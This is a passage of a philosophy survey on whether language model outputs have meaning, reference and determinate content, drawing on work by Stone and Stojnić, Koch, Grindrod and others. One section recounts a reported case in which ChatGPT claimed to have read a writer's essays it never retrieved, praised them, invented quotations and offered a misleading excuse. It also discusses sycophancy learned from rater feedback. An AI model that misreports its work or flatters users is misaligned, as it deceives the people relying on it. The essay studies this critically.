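Stone and Stojnić think that something similar happens in a language model. The model gets its words from texts in which people used them, and this supplies the causal history. Because training gives the two words "racket" different vectors, the activity that leads to an output can correspond to only one of them. As evidence they cite studies from 2019 and 2021 of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. These studies support the view that a network can distinguish the senses of words in its input, but they are weaker evidence that a chatbot selects one sense whenever it outputs an ambiguous word.

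Another weak point in the comparison is that human word selection begins with a thought, and a lexical entry's links to concepts are part of what makes it the entry for a particular word. Stone and Stojnić want to avoid assumptions about minds, so they can't assume that a network has such thoughts. In 2021 Stojnić denied that parrots produce words, partly because they lack a human mental lexicon and language faculty, which language models also lack. The later paper requires only a mechanism that plays a similar role. That seems reasonable, but opponents can still ask whether the role includes linking the word "bat" to a concept of bats.

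### From words to what a sentence says

Stone and Stojnić argue that a word automatically has its standing meaning once somebody has produced it. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats". Her answer is false, and she loses the point even if everybody can see that she knew better. The slip doesn't make "rats" mean cats or make her sentence meaningless.

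They treat Kripke's aardvark similarly. Someone who calls her pet aardvark "Napoleon" has coined a second name with the same spelling, rather than given the emperor's name a new meaning. This is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the pet in its second.

One might object that a chatbot can't follow the conventions of English because, on David Lewis's standard account, people take part in a convention by intentionally coordinating with one another. Stone and Stojnić reply that a chatbot's outputs only have to accord with the conventions. A chess program does not intentionally follow the rules of chess, but its outputs are still moves in the game.

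However, the standing meaning of "she" doesn't determine who the speaker is referring to, and most philosophers appeal to the speaker's intention to explain what does. Stone and Stojnić instead propose that the rules of a language rank the people and things under discussion by prominence, and update the ranking with every word. On their view, a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked candidate that fits its standing meaning.

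The ranking depends partly on coherence relations, the ways one sentence can relate to another. In "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there", the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence were "He likes spinach", readers would wonder what spinach had to do with the journey. They evidently look for a connection even when no word expresses one.

Coherence relations can change what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the second clause describes Liz's reaction to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley.

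An intentionalist could accept these observations and treat the relations as clues to what the speaker intended. Stone and Stojnić answer with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find this sentence odd, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If the comparison between the two halves were only a clue, readers should easily set it aside, because Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the sentence makes sense if "her" refers to Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić say the oddity remains even if the speaker immediately adds that she meant Thatcher. They infer that a rule of English forces readers to take "her" as referring to Reagan.

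The example is good evidence that a speaker can't make a pronoun refer to whomever she likes. But the rule it illustrates applies only once the two halves of the sentence form a comparison, and it doesn't determine which relation holds between Phil's tickling and Liz's poking. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence about Phil and Liz has two logical forms, which are complete representations of its structure, including the coherence relation. Each form determines whom "him" refers to, but the words are compatible with both forms.

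### What Dr. X said and what he meant

Stone and Stojnić also describe two cases in which a man's words mean something other than what he intends, without any slip of the tongue. Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary, who he believes is in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which shows four o'clock, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, or that his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The occasion content of his sentence concerned Jane and seven o'clock, while his speaker meaning concerned Mary and six o'clock.

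In the other case, Dr. X writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse, who carries out a medical test. Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to insist that the nurse had only imagined that the message meant something. In their view, the nurse misunderstood what Dr. X meant but not what the sentence expressed.

This second verdict is less convincing. A letter about a school test is still about a school test if the postman delivers it to the wrong house, and the same may be true of a text message. If so, the nurse misread the message, though reasonably. The Room 9 case better supports the claim that occasion content and speaker meaning can differ.

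But a difference between content and intention doesn't show that content requires no intention. Dr. X intends to speak English, to point at Room 9 and to talk about the patient in it. An intentionalist can say that he has two intentions, one about Mary and one about the patient in that room, and mistakenly thinks they concern the same person. His intention about the patient in the room could then fix who "she" refers to.

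To show that meaning requires no intention, Stone and Stojnić would need meaningful words produced without any relevant intention. Slips come closer, since the quiz contestant did not intend to say "rats". Miller's *Words Without Intentions* likewise proposes a case in which somebody successfully utters a word without intending to utter that specific word. But the contestant did intend to say something in English. Her slip shows that lexical selection overrides intention when the two conflict, which doesn't prove that selection would be enough without any intention.

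Pavese and Radulescu, in *Intentionalism out of control*, discuss a case that Stojnić and colleagues described in 2013. A speaker who wants to talk about Ann says "She is happy", but her arm gets stuck and points at Sue. Stojnić and colleagues judge that "she" refers to Sue. Pavese and Radulescu reply that the arm getting stuck is not an action of the speaker's, so she may not have pointed at or referred to anyone. If reference could occur without an act of referring, they argue, ants that happened to form the shape of "this" beneath an arrow-shaped flock of birds could refer to something. They also imagine a person who makes the noise "she" as a reflex whenever Sue appears, and deny that this person refers to Sue.

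Stojnić can agree about the ants, since they didn't select words when they made their trail, and probably about the reflex too. Pavese and Radulescu accept that people sometimes refer to things unintentionally. They defend a "modest intentionalism", on which the speaker's mental states help determine reference but don't always give her control over it. This view can allow for many cases of accidental reference without implying that a chatbot's words refer.

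An intentionalist might therefore claim instead that a speaker needs only a general intention to use English. This fits both the slips and Dr. X, but the intention to use English is the same whether Sita means the animal or the sporting equipment, so it can't determine which meaning applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recognize this and require more specific intentions, but the more specific the required intention, the harder it is for their view to account for slips and accidents.

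### The argument from criticism

The other main argument starts from complaints about chatbots. Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that Guinzburg published as screenshots in June 2025. She was choosing which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how ChatGPT would know which were best, it replied that it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text.

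Guinzburg later grew suspicious and asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It insisted it was reading "every word" and quoted a phrase about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". She replied that she hadn't written the lines it quoted. ChatGPT then apologised and said it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had more trouble with Substack. Stone and Stojnić point out that this was misleading too, because it hadn't read her Medium articles either.

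Calling the invented quotations false assumes that the outputs had content, and Stone and Stojnić argue that the other complaints assume this too. The praise can only have been flattery if it was about her essay, so "it" in "it's a stunning piece" must have referred to the essay. The complaints thus depend on occasion content as well as standing meaning. The charge of sycophancy, that chatbots tend to output what users want to hear at the expense of accuracy, also depends on content, because one has to know what a text means to tell whether it matches a user's wishes.

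An opponent can restate each complaint in terms of how readers interpret the text. In their 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, Emily Bender and colleagues wrote that people can't help interpreting text in a language they know, whoever or whatever produced it. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's terms, readers gave ChatGPT's outputs an ersatz meaning. A critic could say that Guinzburg naturally took ChatGPT's text as a claim to have read her essays, and that the claim, as she understood it, was false.

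Stone and Stojnić find such restatements cumbersome and warn that they could lead us to think that all meaning, even in human speech, depends on the interpreter. But a cumbersome description can still be accurate, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can block that conclusion by saying that people, unlike chatbots, have intentions. The restatement also accounts for the harm, which came from what the text led Guinzburg to believe. Stone and Stojnić themselves think that some of the flattery would have been manipulative even if it had been true.

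The restatement works less well when readers disagree. Suppose OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, replied that users should take "reading" to mean only that the program had received a link. Guinzburg would rightly answer that this isn't what the sentence means. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a reader who adopted the company's interpretation wouldn't strictly be misunderstanding anything. To justify her complaint, Guinzburg has to appeal to how a competent reader of English would understand the sentence in that conversation. That standard relies on the conventions of English and the preceding text, which is most of what Stone and Stojnić mean by the content of an output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the standard and still deny that it gives the text a meaning of its own, but the denial would then make little practical difference.

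The argument from criticism therefore gives good reason to hold outputs to a public standard of interpretation, but it doesn't show that the standard always picks out a single reading. Guinzburg's complaints were about sentences that had one sensible reading in context. To fairly call the retirement sentence false because the company was insolvent, a critic would first have to establish that the sentence was about the company's position.

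### Green's phatic acts and Koch's objections

Green reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler theory. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker can do. A speaker performs a phatic act when she utters words as words of a language, a locutionary act when she also understands what they mean, and an illocutionary act when she commits herself to their content, for instance by asserting it. An actor who says a line on stage performs a locutionary act without asserting anything.

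Green imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks". He performs a phatic act if his utterance is sensitive to the sentence's grammar, which he might show by agreeing that another verb could replace "anabweka". He can say something true in this way without knowing what he is saying. If dust settled in the shape of the same sentence, there would be no words, since grammar would have played no part in how the dust settled. Language models are sensitive to grammar when they produce text, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual linguistic meaning. Like Stone and Stojnić, he applies this to all kinds of words, including "all" and "must" as well as names.

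Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, agrees that names in model outputs refer but thinks Green has the wrong explanation. Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention that they belong to it. If a competent English speaker coughs and the noise sounds exactly like "go", she has not performed a phatic act. Koch also uses John Searle's story of an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who tries to pass as a German by reciting the one line of German he knows, without understanding it. According to Koch, reciting the line is a phatic act only if the soldier intends to produce a German sentence. Green and Koch both assume that models have no intentions, so Koch concludes that models can't perform phatic acts.

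The cough is weak evidence for this. Its sound didn't depend on the speaker's knowledge of English, so it fails Green's own test of sensitivity to grammar, and Stojnić would add that the speaker selected no word. The soldier has the intention Koch requires, but he also chose a sentence he had learned from German, so we can't tell from his case which of these facts makes his words German.

Koch's other objection is more serious. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody really has that name. He clearly hasn't referred to this person. Yet he is a competent English speaker who knows how to use a name in a sentence. If grammatical competence were enough for reference, it is hard to see why he would have failed.

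Green could answer that an invented name isn't part of the speaker's vocabulary. But "Aristotle" is part of the vocabulary, and is connected to a particular philosopher, because of the history of its use, not its grammar. Green's account seems to need this history too. Stone and Stojnić's account already includes it, so the invented name is no problem for them.

### Applying the view to the retirement sentence

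Stone and Stojnić's rules settle some of the references in the retirement sentence. The chief executive is the prominent woman in the paragraph, so "she" refers to her, and "the company" refers to the company she ran. Even this is more than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow.

English grammar, however, lets "in a strong position" describe either the company or the executive. A link to the preceding sentence could help decide between them. If that sentence were "Sales doubled in her last year", the company reading would fit, because the retirement sentence would naturally report a result of those sales. If it were "Two rival firms had offered her a seat on the board", the executive reading would fit better. But the original paragraph contains no such sentence, so the retirement sentence has two possible logical forms, each with a definite content.

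The example of Sita and Maya is similar. "She was wearing her red glasses" might explain how Sita could see Maya from a distance, or describe how Maya looked. The coherence relation would help determine who "she" refers to, but something has to determine that relation.

When a person writes such a sentence, Stone and Stojnić can appeal to the process that produced it. A journalist presumably formed one structure or the other in producing the sentence. The counterpart in a language model would be a network state that favoured one structure. Evidence about word senses might help identify such a state, because "left" means something different in each reading. It would help less with "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", in which no single word has to change its meaning.

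Their comparison with chess helps here. In chess notation, "Nd2" means that a knight moves to d2. If both of a player's knights can legally move there, the notation doesn't identify which one moved. A chess program that wrote "Nd2" would still have moved a particular knight, because it keeps a record of the board. The retirement sentence is like "Nd2" in such a position, but it is an open question whether a language model has anything like that record.

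Green accepts that nothing may settle what some outputs mean. If a model's training texts often use "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, he says, the name is ambiguous. A mention of Jackie Onassis may make clear which man an output is about, but without such a clue there may be no fact of the matter. He adds that people sometimes speak ambiguously without realising it. Similarly, "The metal is not warm enough" makes a definite claim only given a purpose, such as ironworking or keeping a plate of food warm. He doesn't expect a model to have purposes of its own, but thinks its human readers can often supply one.

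Grindrod also thinks that outputs can be meaningful without communicative intentions, but concedes that the case for requiring these intentions is somewhat plausible and that much of the recent debate about them concerns context-sensitive words.

If neither the surrounding text nor the network favours one reading, Stone and Stojnić should say that the retirement sentence is meaningful but indeterminate. It would still be false if she had never left, but there would be no fact about whose position was strong. They could still claim that chatbot talk is meaningful, but they would have to qualify their further claim that linguistic meaning is enough to determine what an utterance says in context.

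A user could ask the chatbot who was in a strong position. On Stone and Stojnić's theory, the answer would have no special authority over what the original sentence meant, because a human speaker can't settle what "her" refers to by explaining that she meant Thatcher. Any authority the answer has must come from something other than the rules of English.

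## The view that outputs inherit content from human use or from training

Stone and Stojnić appeal to history at one point, when they say that a model produces English words because it got them from people who used them. Other philosophers, who are externalists, think this history also explains what the words refer to. They hold that reference depends on facts outside the user's mind, such as the route by which a word reached her. If they are right, a model could produce a sentence about Madrid even if it knew nothing about Madrid and intended nothing by the sentence.

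### Lucy and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen argue for this with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell. Lucy has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. What she says is false because Kurt Gödel proved it, not Peano, so she must be talking about Peano. Her only belief about him is wrong, and she couldn't tell him apart from any other mathematician, but she can still refer to him because she got his name from people who use it for him.

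A model gets the name in much the same way. Bender and Koller object that models have access only to form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that models learn from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They say that if a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, then "Peano" in its outputs refers to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the underlying principle weak deference, which says that a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a community with a history of using it with that meaning.

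Lucy's case shows that people can refer to somebody without knowing anything true about him, but not that they can do so without intentions, because she presumably intends to talk about whoever the website was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that reference can depend on facts Lucy is unaware of, but they insist on Kripke's requirement that the speaker intend to preserve the name's reference. Without that intention, they say, the name acquires a new reference or none at all.

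Mandelkern and Linzen expect this objection. They reply that any such intention must be slight, since many speakers couldn't put it into words, and that it would amount to a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument for or against models having even this general intention.

### Training in place of Kripke's intention

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the paper to which Green replies, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that names in their outputs refer anyway. On Kripke's picture, somebody first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, and other people then pass the name along. Someone who has heard the name "Feynman" can therefore refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if she can't distinguish him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. A model that has only read text can't point at anything, but Koch thinks it only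 has to join a chain of use that people have already started.

Whether it can join depends on when a speaker needs the intention to preserve reference. Koch thinks requiring this intention for every use of a name would be too demanding. People say "Obama" more or less automatically. A speaker may intend to tell you something about Obama, but she doesn't normally also intend to use his name as the people she learned it from did. When she uses the name, she only has to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, and a system without intentions meets this condition trivially.

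Learning a name is different, because something has to tie the learner's later uses to the earlier ones. Koch accepts that an intention plausibly does this in people. In a model, he says, the design does it, since developers build the network to use words as they are used in the training texts. He notes that developers could have trained it to depart from human usage, and presumably the names in its outputs would then not inherit their reference.

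Koch therefore treats the intention Kripke describes as one way of keeping reference constant and training as another. Kripke's aardvark example is compatible with this. To show that the intention matters in its own right, opponents would need a case in which someone's use of a name continues earlier use, nobody intends anything different, and the name still fails to refer.

Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that Koch misdescribes training. Wheeler thinks training uses human texts only as data about which sequences of words are probable. Somebody who wanted to know how often "and" occurs in philosophy books could count it in Kant and A. J. Ayer, regardless of what either was saying. Wheeler supports his description of training partly with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works, which are weak evidence because a chatbot can give a mistaken account of its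 own workings.

The comparison with counting "and" is also weaker than it looks, because the count might well be the same if the books had been about something else, but a model's probabilities would not. People write "Peano" near "axioms" and "arithmetic" partly because of what Peano did, so he is among the causes of the network's settings, even though reference is not part of the training task. Wheeler himself thinks that a network trained in this way implicitly acquires "a semantics, a conception of the world, and inference". Such a network does not seem too detached from human usage to inherit a name.

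Koch extends his argument to words for kinds. Kripke thought that people fix the word "gold" to whatever substance makes up nearly all of certain samples, and that others can then use the word without knowing what gold consists of. If training can pass on "Peano", it should be able to pass on "gold", "tiger" and "electron" too. Koch, drawing on Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, adds words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", which people can also introduce through examples. Green, who prefers to appeal to phatic acts, calls this whole strategy needlessly controversial.

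Even if Koch is right about all these words, his argument doesn't determine which reading of the retirement sentence is correct. Both readings are about the same woman and the same company. They differ in which of the two was in a strong position, and no fact about what "company" refers to can settle that.

### The dominant source of a system's information

Kripke's picture has trouble with names that change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Europeans who meant to follow that usage misunderstood it and came to use the name for the island. Gareth Evans concluded from such cases that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. Most of what people now believe about "Madagascar" comes from dealings with the island, so they refer to the island even when their beliefs are mistaken.

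By "information" Evans meant beliefs and similar mental states. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Josh Dever recommend keeping theories of this sort but leaving out whatever is specific to human communication. Applied to Evans's theory, this method yields the principle that a term in an AI system denotes the dominant causal source of the information the system stores under that term. Koch, who adopts their method, suggests that in a language model this information is data about which words tend to surround a name. He then traces it back to the people who wrote the training texts. On his account, a name in the output refers to the dominant source of those writers' information.

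This principle works better for a model than for Lucy. The only thing she has heard about "Peano" goes back to something Gödel did, so on a crude version of the principle she would be talking about Gödel. A model's training data usually includes many texts about Peano. Most of the information in them presumably comes from Peano, so a few unreliable websites will make no difference.

### Names with many bearers

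Millions of men are named Muhammad, and a large collection of text will mention many of them. According to weak deference, a model's use of "Muhammad" has the reference that the name has in the community, but the community doesn't use the name to refer to any one man. Lucy doesn't have this problem, because she got "Peano" from one website. When somebody tells a friend about Muhammad from the office, her intention to talk about her colleague seems to settle which man she means, whereas the model's parameters reflect all the Muhammads in its training text at once.

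Evans's principle can help if one applies it to the information that shapes a particular output. When a model outputs "Muhammad" in a paragraph about heavyweight boxing in the 1970s, the information that shapes the paragraph comes mainly from Muhammad Ali, even if the network also stores information about other people with that first name.

A similar answer works for names that come from the user. If she pastes in an email from her colleague Muhammad and asks for a summary, the model's "Muhammad" comes from her message. Koch thinks a chatbot could in principle inherit the reference of a name in this way, though only for that chat.

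Wheeler describes a simpler program that picks out one of two people who share a name. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man when the program sends a message, but the message is still for the one who filled in the form that led to it. This causal connection, with some help from the general intentions of the people who set up the system, determines which Samuel the message is for.

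These answers work because something specific connects the output to one person. Similarly, when a model uses "bat" in reply to a question about flying mammals, the prompt connects the word to one of its senses. If a model writes only that a man named Muhammad bought a car, there may be nothing that connects the sentence to any particular man. This problem isn't specific to models, since a novelist could write the same sentence without referring to anyone real.

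### Photocopies and new sentences

A theory about single words leaves it unclear how a whole sentence could inherit its meaning, particularly one that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald take up this problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They examine the idea, which they credit to the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors, that language models are a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. Such technologies pass on what people have already said. On Lederman and Mahowald's version of the view, models also have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

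If a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her sentence has "basic meaning", because an agent produced it directly. A photocopy of the page has "derived meaning". The copy would still be about Shakespeare even if nobody intended to make it, for instance if the page blew into a faulty photocopier that started by accident. The example is evidence against requiring an intention at every step between the writer and the copy, since a photocopier has no intentions.

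Language models seldom just copy, however, so Lederman and Mahowald work up to them from simpler programs. One program picks single words at random from a collection of texts and prints them in a row. It acts as a photocopier for words, so each word keeps its meaning, but the result is usually gibberish. They judge that if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. The words would inherit their meanings, but nothing would supply the "glue" that binds them together.

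A second program takes an existing sentence and replaces each name with another name at random. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has considered it before, but it clearly means something. Lederman and Mahowald explain the difference by saying that the program is causally sensitive to the grammatical structure of its input and preserves it. As a rough test of such sensitivity, they ask whether the outputs would have a certain feature if the source texts had it, and would lack it if they didn't.

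Preserving grammar isn't generally enough for outputs to inherit meaning, because a sentence can be grammatical nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose intelligibility as the feature to be preserved. A string of words is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Language models seem to pass the test for this feature, since they overwhelmingly produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if developers trained them on it. Intelligible text can be false, so a model that gave 2023 as the year of Shakespeare's birth would still have produced a meaningful sentence.

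On this account, it doesn't matter what units a program works with. A photocopier responds to patches of ink, yet its copies contain words. This weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from tokenisation. If the process reliably turns meaningful words into meaningful words, the fragments it uses in between matter no more than the patches of ink do in photocopying.

But intelligibility can't settle which reading the retirement sentence has, because both readings are intelligible. A process sensitive to intelligibility ensures only that an output has at least one reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of the overheard bat suggests a dilemma. Sita's report had a definite content because she was passing on one person's remark. If a model likewise reproduced one journalist's sentence about a retiring chief executive, the output could inherit the journalist's intended reading, but the model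 would only be copying. If the sentence is new, it has no single author whose choice of reading it could inherit, and the training texts contain many examples of both constructions.

Those who favour derived meaning could escape the dilemma by choosing a finer feature than intelligibility. Lederman and Mahowald mention the coherence of a discourse, though they doubt that it would work. When an ambiguous sentence follows one about doubled sales, human writers nearly always mean the company reading, and a model trained on their texts might inherit this link between context and reading. The proposal would give determinate content to many ambiguous sentences, but not in Millière and Buckner's paragraph, which offers no such context.

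According to Lederman and Mahowald, Cappelen and Dever propose that the right interpretation of generated text is the one that gives its readers the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that happens to sound like "rain". English speakers could use the croak to forecast the weather, but it isn't the English word "rain". The proposal also resembles Hattiangadi and Schoubye's advice on how to choose an ersatz meaning. Under either one, the retirement sentence could have different readings for an investor and a recruiter.

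Lederman and Mahowald are ultimately unconvinced by the comparison with photocopiers, because models can also invent names that could not have come from any earlier text.

### Consumers of names and words with functions

Grindrod points out that Lederman and Mahowald simply stipulate that only agents with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. He argues that models without these states could still use words meaningfully in their own right, and not just produce outputs that have meaning in the way photocopies do. He draws on two existing theories of language to show how.

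The first is a later theory of Evans's, on which each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers add to this information through their own dealings with the thing. Consumers only take it up, but they use the name as fully as producers do. Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. How flexibly they answer questions and rephrase their answers shows that they have taken in the relevant information, but they never meet the people and places named.

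He also cites tests in which a model has to classify the names in a text, such as identifying a person, a place and an organisation in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS". Early studies of models such as BERT and GPT-2 had promising results. These tests are fairly weak evidence, weaker than the flexible answers, because someone could know that "Peano" and "Gödel" both name people and still be unable to use either name for the right person.

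Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, mainly to deal with names with several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to deal with "Muhammad". He mentions Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that what happens after an utterance can help determine what its words referred to. If the conversation goes on to discuss title fights, the earlier "Muhammad" referred to the boxer. One could extend this idea to the retirement sentence, so that a following remark about healthy sales would give it the company reading. But if the conversation ended with the retirement sentence, nothing would settle which reading was correct.

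The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains meaning by function and function by history. A honeybee's dance varies with the location of nectar, and other bees respond by flying to that location. Bees dance as they do because this arrangement helped their ancestors find food. A dance can therefore represent nectar where there is none, in which case it fails to perform its function.

Millikan thinks words have functions of this kind. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, because the arrangement benefits both. The declarative form of a sentence, for example, has the function of giving hearers beliefs, and it keeps this function even when nobody believes what a speaker says. The function depends on how the word or form came to be reproduced, so a speaker doesn't need any particular intention each time she uses it.

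For a model's word to belong to such a history, the word's function must help explain why the model produced it. Grindrod argues that it does. People used the word where they did because of its function, and in learning to predict where it would occur, the network picked up on the factors behind their use. The ant's trail fails this condition, since it matches a sentence only by coincidence. So does a program that predicts each word from the one before, because it captures only rudimentary facts about why people use a word where they do. Grindrod admits that the function explains a model's output in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past usage.

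That approach leaves out the role of hearers in Millikan's theory. People keep using a word because hearers respond to it, whereas pre-training rewards a network for matching existing text whether or not anyone understands the result. Still, developers would soon replace a chatbot whose outputs no one could understand, so hearers' responses do affect which models remain in use.

Of the theories considered so far, Millikan's has the best chance of settling which reading the retirement sentence has, because she gives functions to grammatical constructions as well as words. "She left the door open" and "she left the party in a good mood" use different constructions, each with its own history. The retirement sentence would have the company reading if the model produced it because of the first history, and the executive reading if it did so because of the second. With most ambiguous sentences,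 one construction may well explain the output much better than the other. But both histories might have contributed to the probability of these words, and then the theory would give no single answer.

### Functions that come from training

Grindrod looks at the history of words, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look at the history of a model's internal states. Their title adapts Stevan Harnad's question of how the symbols in older computer programs could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Language models process vectors, so the question becomes whether these vectors are ever about things like dogs or elections, or only about patterns in text.

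Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system. Human language reflects the world people live in, so training on text can satisfy the first condition. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through indirect chains, but a model trained only on text learns about everything this way.

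For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the later stages of training, in which developers reward answers for being accurate as well as helpful and harmless. Suppose one state in the network makes it output "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, and another makes it output "Sydney". Training for accuracy strengthens the first state and weakens the second because Canberra is the capital. The first state then has a function that concerns the world and not just text.

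They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers have trained networks on only the records of moves in a board game and found internal states that encode the positions on the board and affect which move the network outputs. Tracking the board helps predict the next move, so training selects states that track it.

Grindrod agrees that pre-training alone generally doesn't provide functions of this kind. A network could become very good at predicting an elaborate artificial language in which no expression referred to anything. But he finds it odd that human feedback should determine whether outputs have content, because feedback is a marginal part of training and most of a model's abilities come from pre-training. Lederman and Mahowald add that models trained without such feedback also produce apparently meaningful text.

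These objections have some force, but a small change can give a thing a new function, as when cutting a few notches into a blank piece of metal makes it the key to a particular door. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that the later stages of training have become increasingly central to what models can do, so these stages are harder to call marginal now than when Grindrod was writing.

A more serious difficulty is that raters like answers that agree with them. Training may preserve a state that helps a model please them, whether or not that state carries information about the facts. The argument is therefore more convincing where somebody checks the answers, as with arithmetic, than where raters go by their impressions.

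This account could in principle settle what the retirement sentence means, because it concerns the states that cause an output. If the paragraph were about a real company, and a state that represented the company's finances led the model to output "in a strong position", that would favour the company reading. If the model made the story up, there would be no company for the state to carry information about. A defender of the account would then have to say that the network tracks the situation described in the story, much as the other networks track a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's states may not match human concepts. The network might have a single state for something like a departure on good terms, which wouldn't distinguish the company's position from its chief executive's.

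### What the designers intended

Wheeler thinks that the content of outputs comes from the people who designed the system. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to. ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to give true and relevant answers, and Wheeler thinks they largely succeeded. He thinks human texts matter as well. If a perfect duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, without training on human writing, its outputs would be neither true nor false.

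A designer's intentions can give meaning to outputs she never thought about. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a very precise thermometer may show a temperature nobody has thought about, and its reading still refers to that temperature. But they doubt that designers' intentions explain meaning in language models generally. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, while another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model could produce meaningful text.

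They raise a similar objection to tracing meaning to the user's intentions. If a random process happened to generate a sensible prompt, the model's answer would seem just as meaningful as if a person had typed the prompt. Wheeler could reply that purposes do matter in this way, since a stick that happens to be a metre long is not a ruler until somebody uses it to measure. The reply is less convincing for text, because the first team could read their model's sentences as easily as the second team could.

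Even if general intentions are enough to make an output meaningful, they select one reading only when something connects each output with one content. The makers of a thermometer choose a scale that matches each output to one temperature. The bank's system links each message to one customer's record. The designers of a chatbot presumably intend its sentences to mean what they mean in English, but the retirement sentence has two readings in English. The designers might also intend the chatbot's answer to settle what the sentence meant when a user asks who was in a strong position. But then the answer the model would give determines the reading, and the designers' intention only makes that answer authoritative.

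## The view that communicative dispositions fix content directly

If the answer a chatbot would give can settle what its sentence meant, perhaps nobody's intention is needed to make that answer authoritative. On the direct dispositional view, the retirement sentence has the company reading if the chatbot is disposed to explain it, build on it and correct it in ways that fit that reading. These dispositions fix the sentence's meaning, as a journalist's intention fixes the meaning of hers, whether or not the chatbot intends anything.

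Nobody seems to have defended this view of language models in full, though a few authors come close. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) adopts a definition of meaning that does not depend on consciousness or mental states, and concludes that "models can mean". The paper answers the objection that any meaning in a model's text is really the reader's by arguing that the same reasoning would leave other people's words without meaning too. That doesn't follow, because people have reasons beyond the words to credit one another with meaning, such as having learned to speak in much the same way. The reply would also show at most that models mean something, and would leave open which of two readings a sentence has.

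A fuller version of the view must draw on theories that philosophers developed to explain meaning in human language. Paul Horwich, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker each explain some part of meaning in terms of what speakers regularly do or would do.

### Use and convention

In his 1998 book *Meaning*, Horwich argues that a word means what it does because of a basic regularity in its use, the one that best explains everything else people do with the word. For "and", the regularity is roughly that people accept "p and q" when and only when they accept both "p" and "q". Nobody has to intend "and" to mean conjunction. But accepting a sentence is still a state of mind, so to apply the account to a language model, one would have to replace acceptance with something like a tendency to output the sentence, affirm it when asked and rely on it later.

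Lewis's theory in "Languages and Language" (1975) starts from a whole language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains that Lewis treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. Such functions are abstract objects, and any number of them would pair the sentences of English with different meanings. A community speaks one of them because it has a convention of doing so. A convention solves a coordination problem that people could have solved just as well in another way, as when everybody in a country drives on the left.

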